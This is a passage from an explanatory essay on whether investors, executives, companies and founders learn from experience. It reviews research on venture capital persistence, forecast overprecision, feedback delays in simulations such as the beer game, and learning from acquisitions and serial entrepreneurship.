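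Studies do seem to disagree about how much skill in venture investing has faded. When Korteweg and Sørensen split their sample at 1997, the share of venture returns due to skill fell from 11% in the earlier period to 4% in the later one. Harris and colleagues, whose data run fourteen years longer, found that venture persistence weakened after 2000 but survived. Their evidence on newer funds is less certain because many of the companies had not yet been sold. At the end of 2020, unsold companies made up 49% of the value of venture funds from 2010 and 87% of the value of those from 2015. Their results did hold when they dropped the funds that started after 2012.

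*Performance Persistence in Private Equity* (Ergüzel, 2026), a literature review, finds that persistence partly reflects skill, especially in venture capital, as well as structural advantages and measurement artefacts. "Skill" here means only that some firms keep earning more than others. Korteweg and Sørensen's model cannot distinguish a firm that chooses startups well from one that has first pick of them.

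### Early success and access to deals

Nanda, Samila and Sorenson tried to separate those two in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2018; published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2020). They took the investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008 and checked which of the startups had gone public or been bought by 2016. About one investment in five ended in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

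Each extra IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments, an 8% improvement on the average rate. About half of this advantage came from where and when the firm invested. When Nanda and colleagues compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of startup, each extra early IPO predicted a 4% improvement. The advantage shrank as firms made more investments and disappeared by about the 60th company. Since the average fund backed about 18 companies, the advantage lasted into the third or fourth fund.

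They then asked where the early success came from. If it reflected a talent for choosing or advising startups, it should have little to do with how other firms fared. So they looked at the startups that other firms had backed in the same year, state, industry and stage as a venture firm's first ten investments. The success of those startups predicted the firm's own later record about as well as its own early success did, even though the firm had no stake in them. A firm that happened to start in a booming segment did better for years afterwards.

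When firms with early success moved into segments where they had not invested before, they chose no better than other firms. This suggests that their early success did not come from an ability to foresee booms.

The kind of deal the firms took part in did change after early success. They invested more often alongside other venture firms and in larger groups, and they became better connected in the network of co-investors. They also put a smaller share of their money into first financing rounds, when startups are hardest to judge. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained after Nanda and colleagues allowed for year, state, industry and stage.

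Nanda and colleagues attribute early winners' continued success to better access to deals. Anyone who pays the price can buy a share on a stock exchange, but a promising startup can choose its investors. Founders accept lower valuations from more prestigious firms, according to a 2004 paper by David Hsu that Nanda and colleagues cite. They also quote Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said that success in venture capital is "probably 10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals" and being chosen by founders. If founders and other investors mistake early luck for skill, the lucky firm sees better startups, and its later results then look like evidence of skill. Even an investor with an algorithm that could identify the best startups would still have to persuade their founders to accept the investment.

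This evidence is indirect. Nanda and colleagues could not see which deals a firm had wanted and failed to get. Firms that give founders good advice would also be expected to get invited into large groups of co-investors, so allowing for those invitations may remove some real skill. The comparison with other firms' startups is stronger, because a firm's talent for picking or advising particular companies cannot have caused other firms' startups to succeed. That comparison would mislead if better firms tended to start out in the same booming segments, but the result survived a test that allowed for a fair amount of such clustering. The measure also counts IPOs and company sales, not profits, so it misses a firm's skill at giving up on bad investments early or putting more money into its best ones.

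The access explanation fits the difference between markets, since persistence is almost absent among mutual funds, which buy shares that anyone can buy. It also fits a finding by Shi and colleagues, which Nanda and colleagues report, that well-connected venture firms had more success than others only in booms, when money was plentiful and founders could be choosy.

Investors in funds also have limited access, because the best venture firms restrict the size of their funds and favour their existing investors. An investor letter published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) recommends that investment committees first ask why they expect to find extraordinary managers and be allowed to invest a meaningful amount in their funds.

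### Does persistence mean that investors learn?

An investment firm's continuing success may not mean that it has learned from experience. Across firms, a doubling of past investments was associated with an IPO rate 0.6 percentage points higher. But when Nanda and colleagues compared each firm with its own earlier record, success fell with experience. The difference across firms probably arises because firms with poor records can't raise another fund and drop out.

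Another model let each firm have its own starting level and rate of improvement. The average rate was close to zero, and the firms that started best declined the most. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if firms learned something, but whatever they learn is small compared with the effect of luck.

New firms also do well. Among venture funds that started after 2000, first-time funds averaged a PME of 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds whose predecessor was in the top quartile at fundraising. The difference is not statistically significant, but investors who insisted on a track record gained nothing by it. Many first-time funds may not be run by beginners, though, because experienced partners often leave established firms to start their own, as Harris and colleagues point out. Nanda and colleagues cite research by Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, which found that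 most of the persistence in venture performance comes from individual partners rather than firms. That persistence could reflect either judgment or contacts, since partners can take both with them when they move.

Whatever buyout firms learned about investing didn't seem to carry over to new kinds of fund. When they branched out from their original style, their new funds averaged a PME of 0.88, against 1.16 for all buyout funds with a known predecessor. The 0.88 average comes from only 25 funds. In venture, 22 funds of this kind did about as well as the rest.

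If performance doesn't persist, that doesn't prove that nobody learned. Harris and colleagues suggest that buyout firms may have learned from each other, and that skilled people can move easily between firms. If every firm adopts the same improvements, none of them stays ahead, and luck decides the ranking. Investors may not benefit, because firms that all know how to improve a company will bid up its price. Economists make a similar argument about mutual funds, where new money flows to a good manager until the fund is too big to beat the market.

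## Do executives' forecasts get better with experience?

An executive's forecast is easier to judge than a venture fund's record because it includes a number and a date, so anyone can compare the number with the result on that date.

### Three errors with one name

People use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Optimism is expecting too much on average. Overprecision is being too sure of a forecast, and so allowing for too narrow a range of results. Overplacement is overrating one's own ability compared with other people's. If a company's sales grow by 5% in an average year, but often by 20 points more or less, an executive who forecasts 5%, give or take two points, is overprecise but not optimistic, while one who forecasts 15%, give or take 30, is optimistic but not overprecise. Neither forecast shows whether the executive overrates their own ability compared with other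 executives'.

Researchers measure overprecision by asking forecasters for an interval. For an 80% interval, the forecaster gives a low figure that the result has a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so their 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time. If results follow a normal curve, a well-calibrated 80% interval must extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the average. An interval that extends only half a standard deviation each way will contain the result about 38% of the time.

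Detecting errors this large takes far fewer results than the roughly 620 yes-or-no calls needed to identify a manager with a small edge. Suppose someone's 80% intervals contain the result only 36% of the time. After seven independent forecasts, an observer could reasonably call anyone whose intervals contained three or fewer of the results overprecise. That rule would mislabel a well-calibrated forecaster about 3% of the time and catch the 36% forecaster nearly 80% of the time. Executives who make forecasts every year could in principle discover their own overprecision within a decade.

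### What finance chiefs know about the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports on 13,346 forecasts collected from American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, between June 2001 and March 2011. Each quarter, executives predicted the S&P 500's return over the next year and gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. The actual return fell inside the range 36.3% of the time. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 covered 42.2 points.

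Executives who answered the same survey were all forecasting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only 40 results, and the one-year periods overlap. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and estimated the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points, so 36% is still far below 80%. They cite a separate survey of Japanese chief executives that also found a hit rate of 36.3%.

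The 2008 market crash explains only some of the misses. None of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 gave an interval wide enough to include the following year's fall, and it would be harsh to blame them. But even in the calmest part of the sample, from June 2003 to November 2006, the hit rate was only 59%. Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause either. Ben-David and colleagues asked the executives how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. Those whose guesses were far from the answer of 20 were no more overprecise than the others.

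Busy executives may have answered an unpaid survey carelessly, and only 5% to 8% of those invited answered at all. But carelessness would not obviously make their intervals too narrow, and their average forecast was good. In the longer sample in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), executives expected an average return of 5.0% a year, exactly what the market returned from 2000 to 2018. Their forecasts had no detectable power to predict the following year's return, and their main error was overestimating how much they knew.

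Older executives did not forecast better. Finance chiefs over 50 gave narrower ten-year intervals than those under 40, and one-year intervals did not differ detectably with age.

### What a miss teaches

Boutros and colleagues could identify who made 14,800 of the forecasts, so they could follow individual executives as results came in. In the full sample, 31.5% of the 80% intervals contained the actual result. In the surveys added since the earlier study, from late 2011 on, 24% did.

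When a result fell outside an executive's forecast interval, the executive widened the next interval by an average of 2.0 points, from 12.3 points, and widened it more on the side of the miss. An interval based on the market's history would have been 40.6 points wide, so the correction closed about 7% of the gap. About half of the executives who missed widened their next interval. Among those who did, the next interval contained the result 29% of the time, compared with 19% among those who did not.

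Executives whose interval had contained the result narrowed the next one by 5.6 points, while those who had missed widened theirs by 2.0. At those rates, the average width stops changing when 26% of intervals are hits, which is close to the rate Boutros and colleagues observed. For the width to settle at an 80% hit rate, each miss would have to add about 22 points. This calculation is rough, partly because executives who scored a hit had started with wider intervals, and some of the later narrowing is probably regression to the mean. But it shows how people can react sensibly to every result and stay badly calibrated, since a hit feels like evidence of skill even though a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one four times in five.

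Boutros and colleagues sorted executives by the average width of their first four forecast intervals, then measured how they reacted to later misses. The executives who started with the narrowest intervals, and so most needed to widen them, learned the least from those misses.

| Average width of first four intervals | Widening after a later miss |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | 0.3 points (3%) |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points (8%) |
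| More than 20 points | 7.4 points (24%) |

The 0.3 points in the top row is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Practice helped only at first. Executives who missed on their first response widened their forecast interval by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss no longer had any effect. One finance chief answered the survey 44 times, starting with an interval five points wide. The running average width rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 after the 44th. Among the four executives who made more than 40 forecasts, this one ended with the widest interval.

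Boutros and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of Bayesian learning, in which a person combines an existing belief with each new result in proportion to the evidence behind each. Suppose an executive holds a belief about how much the market varies as firmly as if it rested on N past years. After a new return, the updated belief is

new variance = (N × old variance + squared surprise) / (N + 1),

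where the surprise is the distance between the return and the executive's average expectation. Take someone who believes the standard deviation is 5.5 points, the average in the survey, when the true figure is about 17, and who then sees a return 20 points away from the forecast. If N is 10, the belief rises to 8.0 points. If N is 50, it rises only to 6.1. N also grows by one with every result, so each new surprise counts for less than the last.

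The model fits the slow correction and the fading response to misses. It does not explain why executives start out so sure, which Boutros and colleagues take as given. Decades of stock market returns are publicly available, and someone who based their first forecast on them would have been roughly calibrated.

### Forecasts of their own company

A finance chief may care little about the S&P 500. Managers see their own company's sales every month and can influence them, so one might expect them to forecast sales better than the index.

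In some ways they are better. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, describe a monthly survey of about 1,750 American companies that asks managers for five possible outcomes over the next year and a probability for each. Expected growth strongly predicted actual growth, and managers who said they were less certain made larger errors. In *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty*, Bloom, Davis and colleagues (2020) found something similar in a US Census Bureau survey of 35,000 manufacturing plants, where plants whose results had varied more in the past reported wider ranges of possible future results.

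The managers' ranges were still much too narrow. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) compared the monthly survey's sales forecasts with actual sales over the next four quarters. Managers were not optimistic, as sales grew slightly faster on average than they had forecast. But the probabilities they gave implied an average error of 3.5 percentage points, and the actual average was 18.3. That is about five times what they expected, whereas the stock market's standard deviation was about three times what finance chiefs believed. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that closer feedback corrects overprecision.

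This evidence is also stronger than the stock market evidence, because each company has its own result. Barrero's data cover late 2014 to mid-2019, a calm period for the American economy, so a common shock is unlikely to explain the errors. The gap between expected and actual errors was typically 10 to 20 points across months and company sizes, and it was similar for public and private companies. Barrero did not measure whether individual managers improved with practice, so the data on finance chiefs remain the best evidence on that.

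Managers also expected current conditions to last longer than they did. For each additional percentage point of sales growth in the latest quarter, they overestimated their company's growth over the following year by another 0.2 points.

Ben-David and colleagues found that executives also gave narrow ranges when forecasting returns on their own companies' investment projects. In 2007 they asked finance chiefs for the expected return on that year's projects, again with an 80% interval, and the answers implied a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Public companies' returns on invested capital had a standard deviation of 36.5 points, but this is a loose benchmark because it covers everything a company owns, not just its new projects. Executives who were more overprecise about the stock market were also more overprecise about their own projects, so overprecision seems to be partly a personal trait.

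### What overconfidence does to companies

An executive who underestimates how widely results can vary will see less danger in borrowing and in large projects. Ben-David and colleagues found that companies whose finance chiefs were overprecise in this way borrowed and invested modestly more. Companies whose finance chiefs were one standard deviation more overprecise about the next year's market had debts about 1.3 percentage points higher as a share of assets, against an average of 22.5%. Overprecision about the ten-year return went with 0.6 points more investment, against an average of 8.7% of assets. Investment also rose in the two years after an overprecise finance chief took office. But a board that had already decided to expand might have chosen a bolder person, as with Bertrand and Schoar's managers.

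Barrero estimated the cost of the errors with a model of companies that hire and dismiss staff as their prospects change. In the model, managers who think each change in sales is lasting and certain adjust their workforce too much, which is expensive. Replacing such a manager with one whose beliefs were accurate would raise the typical company's value by 2.1%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how much it costs to hire and dismiss people. Barrero's published version (2022) keeps the findings on narrow ranges and on current conditions.

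Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Their salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious executive would cash in options that had become very valuable. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed executives who held on to such options as overconfident. Their measure reflects executives' faith in their own company, which is closer to optimism and overplacement than to overly narrow forecast ranges.

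*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) found that investment rose and fell more with available cash at companies run by overconfident chief executives. The paper argues that an executive who thinks investors undervalue the company's shares will avoid selling new ones, and so spends freely only when the company has its own money. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9% when such an executive announced a deal, compared with 0.12% when other chief executives did.

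Overconfident executives may also try things that better-calibrated ones would refuse. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) used similar measures and found that between 1993 and 2003 companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and obtained more patents, both in total and for a given research budget. This held only in innovative industries, and the companies' share prices were also more volatile. A company could therefore benefit from a chief executive's boldness and still be wise to have someone else forecast its cash flows.

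Promotion may favour overconfident people even if boards do not want them. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Goel and Thakor (2008) in which managers who take large risks tend either to reach the top or to lose their jobs, while cautious ones stay in middle management. Those who reach the top then have a record of bold decisions that worked, which prepares them poorly to judge how often such decisions fail.

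### Starting from other people's results

If experience corrects overprecision this slowly, executives could learn from other people's experience. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed this in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They contrast an inside view, in which people base a forecast on the details of their own plan, with an outside view, in which they first look at how similar cases turned out.

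Kahneman's own example was a team he had joined to write a school curriculum. Its members, including a curriculum expert, guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had not used this experience in his own guess because he was thinking about the plan.

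The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, records how far each result differed from its forecast, and uses the distribution of those differences to adjust the new forecast. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) supplied the data for 258 transport projects. On average, rail cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, so the forecasters as a group had apparently learned nothing from them.

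In 2004 Flyvbjerg turned these figures into guidance for the British transport department. A rail project needed 40% added to its base estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The guidance was first used on a proposed Edinburgh tram line with a base estimate of £255 million. Its planners had added a contingency of about 25%, for a total of roughly £320 million, but an 80% chance of staying within budget required £400 million.

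Comparisons with other methods favour reference class forecasting, at least for projects. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on real projects against the usual techniques, including simulations based on details of the plan, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration.

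Basing forecasts on similar past projects can't remove every cause of overruns. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate costs deliberately to win approval, and they can also choose a flattering set of past projects for comparison. A larger budget may tempt contractors to spend it.

In business strategy, the harder problem is finding the reference class. The finance chiefs had an excellent one in the market's history, and railway planners had the forecast and final costs of dozens of earlier railways. Target's planners would have needed records of other retailers' entries into foreign countries, including their sales forecasts, which companies rarely publish. They would also have had to decide whether a chain that opened ten stores belonged in the same class as one that planned to open more than a hundred in its first year.

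## How do people learn when results come late?

Unlike finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market, most business decisions change the results that managers learn from, often months later. Researchers study this with simulated companies, in which players work through months or years of business in an hour or two. Because the researchers write the rules, they can measure how far players' decisions fall short of good ones.

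### The beer game

The best-known simulation is the beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for management students. Four players each run one stage of a supply chain. The retailer orders beer from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews it. Orders and deliveries both take time, so a player waits at least three or four weeks for an order, and longer if the supplier has run out. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

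In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and company executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Swings in orders grew larger up the supply chain. Customers raised their purchases by four cases a week, but the factories' orders rose from four cases to an average peak of 32. The typical player fell 35 cases behind on deliveries and a few weeks later had 40 cases in stock. Sterman started with 48 games and dropped those whose handwritten records contained serious errors. The dropped games tended to have slightly wilder swings, so the true average was probably worse.

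Much of the swing comes from ignoring beer that is already on its way. Suppose a player has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep that many, has been ordering four cases a week, and receives each order after three weeks. In week 1 the player's customer starts taking eight cases a week, and the player knows at once that this will continue. The player could order the eight cases just sold plus however many the stock is short of 12. Alternatively, the player could also count the beer on order, and aim to have 16 cases (two weeks' sales) on the way before placing each new order.

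| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on order | New order | Stock, counting beer on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The player needs 12 extra cases because four cases arrive and eight go out each week for three weeks. A player who counts the beer on order buys all 12 in week 1. A player who ignores it orders for the same gap again each week, buying 4, 8, 12 and then 8 extra cases, which is 20 too many. That player orders nothing from week 6 to week 9, and by week 13 has run out and owes a customer four cases. Gibson (2000), in *Feedback Delays*, compares this kind of mistake to buying a new car every time the garage is empty.

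Sterman described the players' behaviour with a rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order),

where α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value of both is 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two thirds. One factory player, with a β of 0, ordered as many as 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in stock. On another team, the distributor's orders also reached 50, but the factory player counted all the beer on order and made the swings smaller.

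Real managers keep records of what they have ordered, so they are unlikely to make this mistake with their own stock. Sterman thinks it happens across whole industries, such as commercial construction, where companies cannot see how much their competitors are already building.

The players also drew the wrong conclusion from the game. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell back. Many thought they needed better forecasts of demand, but the player in the table who ignored beer on order had a perfect forecast. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all their players how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still occurred.

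### Changing the length of the delay

The beer game combines delays with missing information and other people's mistakes, so it cannot show how much harm the delay does by itself. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied the delay in a small pilot experiment. Participants set a company's production over 30 periods, trying to keep stock near its target without changing production too sharply. In some trials, their production decisions also raised or lowered sales, either immediately or after two or four periods. Diehl scored participants by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. In those trials, the average score was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-period delay and 0.53 with a four-period delay, so delay had no detectable effect. Scores improved with practice over the 13 trials.

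Only nine people finished the pilot, so it could have missed a moderate effect. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) reports a fuller experiment in which longer delays did make performance worse.

Diehl's participants had another advantage, since he told them how long the delay was. Managers rarely know this. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of feedback delay on learning*, used computer simulations to test four ways of learning to divide a resource between uses, from simple to sophisticated. All four led to the best division when there was little or no delay, or when the simulated manager judged its length correctly. When the manager misjudged it, he or she learned much more slowly and in many cases never found the best division.

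Suppose advertising takes six months to raise sales, but a manager believes it takes three. When sales rise, the manager credits whatever the company was spending on three months ago, and may cut the advertising that worked. More results do not correct this error in credit assignment, because the manager misreads each one the same way.

*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports the experiments most relevant to business strategy, because some of the participants were experienced managers. Both the managers and the general participants ran a simulated service company. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that brought quick results, even when slower ones were better. The managers also held more firmly to the beliefs they had brought with them, and when the simulated company did not work the way they assumed,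 they did worse than people without their experience.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that, in a similar simulation, noise hurt learning only when delays were short. People facing long delays probably learned so little from results that clearer results would not have helped much.

Practice seems to improve people's results more than their understanding. In Paich and Sterman's *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), participants launched and managed a new product several times. Their average results improved, but they did much worse when the market reacted strongly to their decisions, and experience did not reduce that gap. They had changed how much weight they gave to different information without learning how the market worked.

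In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, participants managed simulated software projects, and explanations helped them more than results did. Those who received cognitive feedback, which tells people how the parts of the task are related and how they have been making their decisions, did best. Those who received advice beforehand on how to approach the task came next. In the beer game, Croson and Donohue found that letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings somewhat.

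### How experience teaches the wrong lesson

The beer game players who blamed their customers had learned a false lesson from experience. Barbara Levitt and James March, in *Organizational Learning* (1988), call this superstitious learning, in which people feel they have learned from experience but are wrong about which actions caused which results. If a company reorganises its sales team just before a boom, its managers will probably remember the reorganisation as a success and repeat it. Levitt and March point out that almost any routine seems to work in very good times, and almost none seems to work in very bad times.

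Companies can also drop a good option after a bad result, which Denrell and March (2001) called the hot stove effect. Suppose a risky kind of project is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $8 million, for an average gain of $2 million. Each company keeps trying such projects until its total result falls below zero. Half of all companies lose money on the first attempt and stop. Another eighth gain once, then lose twice and stop. After three attempts, five companies in eight have given up on an option that makes money on average.

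A company that overrates a project because of early luck will keep going, and later results will correct its view. A company that gives up after poor early results gets no such correction, so learners underrate options more often than they overrate them. Denrell and March showed that this makes learners avoid risky options and new ones, which tend to go badly at first because nobody has practised them. Giving up can still be sensible, since each further attempt costs money. Late results make the problem worse if the company gives up on a slow project before it has had time to make money.

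Companies can also learn to neglect work that pays off slowly. Rahmandad notes in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (2008) that many actions affect performance only by changing a company's resources and capabilities, which takes time. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman describe what they call a capability trap, in which managers under pressure move people from improvement work, such as maintenance and training, to production. Output rises immediately, and the damage appears later.

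Suppose a team works 100 hours a week, 80 on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes one unit per hour of production. If it drops maintenance, output jumps from 80 to 100 units a week. Without maintenance, output per hour falls by 2% a week, so weekly output is back to 80 after about 11 weeks. But total output since the change stays ahead of what the old schedule would have produced until the 25th week. A manager who reviews the change after three months would conclude that it had worked. By the end of six months the team is making about 59 units a week. Restarting maintenance would then be the right decision, but it would look like a mistake because output would at first fall to about 47 units a week.

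Repenning and Sterman add that when output rises under pressure, managers often conclude that the workers had been lazy. The managers then apply more pressure when output falls.

People also misjudge decisions when the result is clear. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), asked people to rate medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Participants who were asked whether they should consider the outcome said they should not, but they did so anyway.

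When the judge does not know what information the decision maker had, an outcome is some evidence of whether the decision was good, but usually weak evidence. If good decisions succeed 60% of the time, bad ones succeed 40% of the time, and half of all decisions are good, one success raises the chance that a decision was good only from 50% to 60%. A board that treats a single failure as proof of bad judgment gives its executives a reason to avoid risky projects like those above.

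### Do companies get better at buying other companies?

Corporate acquisitions are a good test of these ideas because most companies make few of them, results take years to arrive, and the buyer often absorbs the acquired company into its own accounts.

Jerayr Haleblian and Sydney Finkelstein (1999) studied 449 acquisitions in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*. The relationship between experience and performance was U-shaped. Companies that had made a few acquisitions did worse than beginners, and companies that had made many did better again. They suggest that buyers with a little experience apply the lessons of their first deal to companies that are too different, while more experienced buyers know when those lessons apply. Acquisitions did better when the target resembled the buyer's earlier targets, which fits this explanation.

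Other explanations also fit. A company may buy the best target first. It is also more likely to make a second acquisition if the first went well, so regression to the mean alone would make the second look worse. Companies whose deals failed tend to stop buying, so the very experienced buyers may have been better from the start. Haleblian and Finkelstein also measured performance by how the buyer's share price reacted to the announcement, which reflects what investors expected rather than what the deal eventually earned.

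Maurizio Zollo directly tested for superstitious learning in acquisitions by American banks (*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, 2009). The more successful managers believed their past acquisitions had been, the worse the next one performed. This suggests managers became too confident in what they thought they had learned, but regression to the mean could explain part of the decline.

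Later work has not settled on a U-shape. Mathew Hayward (2002) found that companies learned most from earlier acquisitions that were moderately similar to the new one and had produced small losses. David King and colleagues (2004) combined many earlier studies and found that a buyer's acquisition experience did not explain how well its deals performed. The effect of experience probably depends on details that a count of past deals leaves out.

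People can learn more from each result by reviewing it. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that structured debriefs, in which participants discuss what happened and why, improved performance by about 25% on average. Many of the studies involved training exercises, where people learn the result within hours and can still remember their decisions. When a result takes three years to arrive, people need a written record of what they expected and why. Without one, reviewers are likely to show outcome bias, because they can't check whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

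The best evidence for writing down lessons from acquisitions is a study of 228 acquisitions by American banks (Zollo and Harbir Singh, *Deliberate Learning in Corporate Acquisitions*, 2004). Experience alone did not predict better results, but banks that had turned their experience into manuals, checklists and other tools did better. Banks that write manuals may also be better managed in other ways, so the study does not prove that the manuals caused the better results. A manual can also preserve the wrong lessons if the deals behind it succeeded by luck.

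## Do founders get better with practice?

Founders get even less practice than companies that buy other companies. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) traced 8,753 people who had founded companies with venture capital by 2000. Only 708 of them had founded more than one, and on average they started the second more than five years after the first.

### Second companies

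Gompers and colleagues counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. After allowing for industry, year, location, stage and the investor's experience, founders had a 25.0% chance of success with a second or later company and a 20.9% chance with a first one. This advantage almost disappeared for founders whose earlier company had failed, so it may not reflect learning from practice.

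| Founder's record | Counting each founder | Counting each company once | Comparing companies with the same venture firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Earlier company failed | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Earlier company succeeded | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

If starting a company taught people how to do it, founders who had failed should also do better than beginners. In the first column they are ahead by 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. In the second column they are ahead by about four points, which is significant, but the gap shrinks to 1.2 points among companies backed by the same venture firm. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), a summary by one of the researchers, gives slightly different figures of 18% for beginners and 20% for founders who had failed.

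Even these small gaps may overstate the benefit of experience. Gompers and colleagues' data included a second company only if it raised venture capital, and investors presumably turned away many founders who had failed. In the data, 36.7% of people who founded another company had succeeded with their first, compared with 24.3% of people who founded only one.

The table also shows how little one result reveals about a founder. Founders who succeeded with their first company and founders who failed are 100 points apart in success rate on that company, but only 8.5 points apart on their second (30.3% against 21.8%). If founders learn nothing in between, the reliability of a single result is therefore about 0.085. By the formula used earlier, about half of the variation in founders' average results would still be due to luck after 11 companies, which would take more than 50 years at one every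 five years.

### Talent, timing or reputation

Founders who have succeeded once might be more talented, or they might only find it easier to hire engineers and win customers. To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues split each founder's first result into two parts. The first, which they called market timing, is how well other startups founded in the same industry and year did. For example, 52% of computer startups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The second, which they called managerial skill, is how the founder did relative to those other startups, although this also includes the quality of the idea.

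Market timing and managerial skill both predicted later success. Founders whose first company started in a good industry and year (the 75th percentile) had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their next one, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. The gap for managerial skill was about the same size. Founders with good timing also tended to repeat it, so Gompers and colleagues concluded that timing was a skill.

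It is doubtful that some founders are skilled at timing the market. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, and someone who stayed in computing through the 1990s would have been there for the internet boom without having foreseen it. Once Gompers and colleagues controlled for both industry and year, good timing in the first company no longer predicted good timing in the next. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that venture firms with early success did not foresee later booms.

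The evidence that reputation matters is stronger. Founders who timed their first company well also beat their competitors with the next one. If the same people simply tended to have both good timing and good management, founders who first beat their competitors should later have shown better timing, but they did not. Gompers and colleagues think customers, employees and suppliers are more willing to commit to a founder whose last company did well. Wealth is a less likely explanation, because rich founders could fund their companies themselves at first, yet previously successful founders raised venture capital earlier than first-time founders did.

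Backing from a more experienced venture firm was associated with better odds only for founders who had not yet succeeded. First-time founders had a 20.9% chance of success with a more experienced firm and 14.3% with a less experienced one. For previously successful founders, the figures were 32.2% and 31.6%. An experienced firm's reputation may help founders who lack one of their own, but the firm may also be better at spotting talent that others have missed.

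### Shops, industries and age

Small shops give their owners quicker results than venture-backed startups do. In *Serial Entrepreneurship*, Lafontaine and Shaw (2016) used data on every retail goods or services business that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011. According to Stanford GSB (2014), about 2.5 million opened, 2.2 million closed, and the median business lasted 24 months. Repeat owners ran 25.6% of the businesses, and businesses tended to last longer when their owners had run one before.

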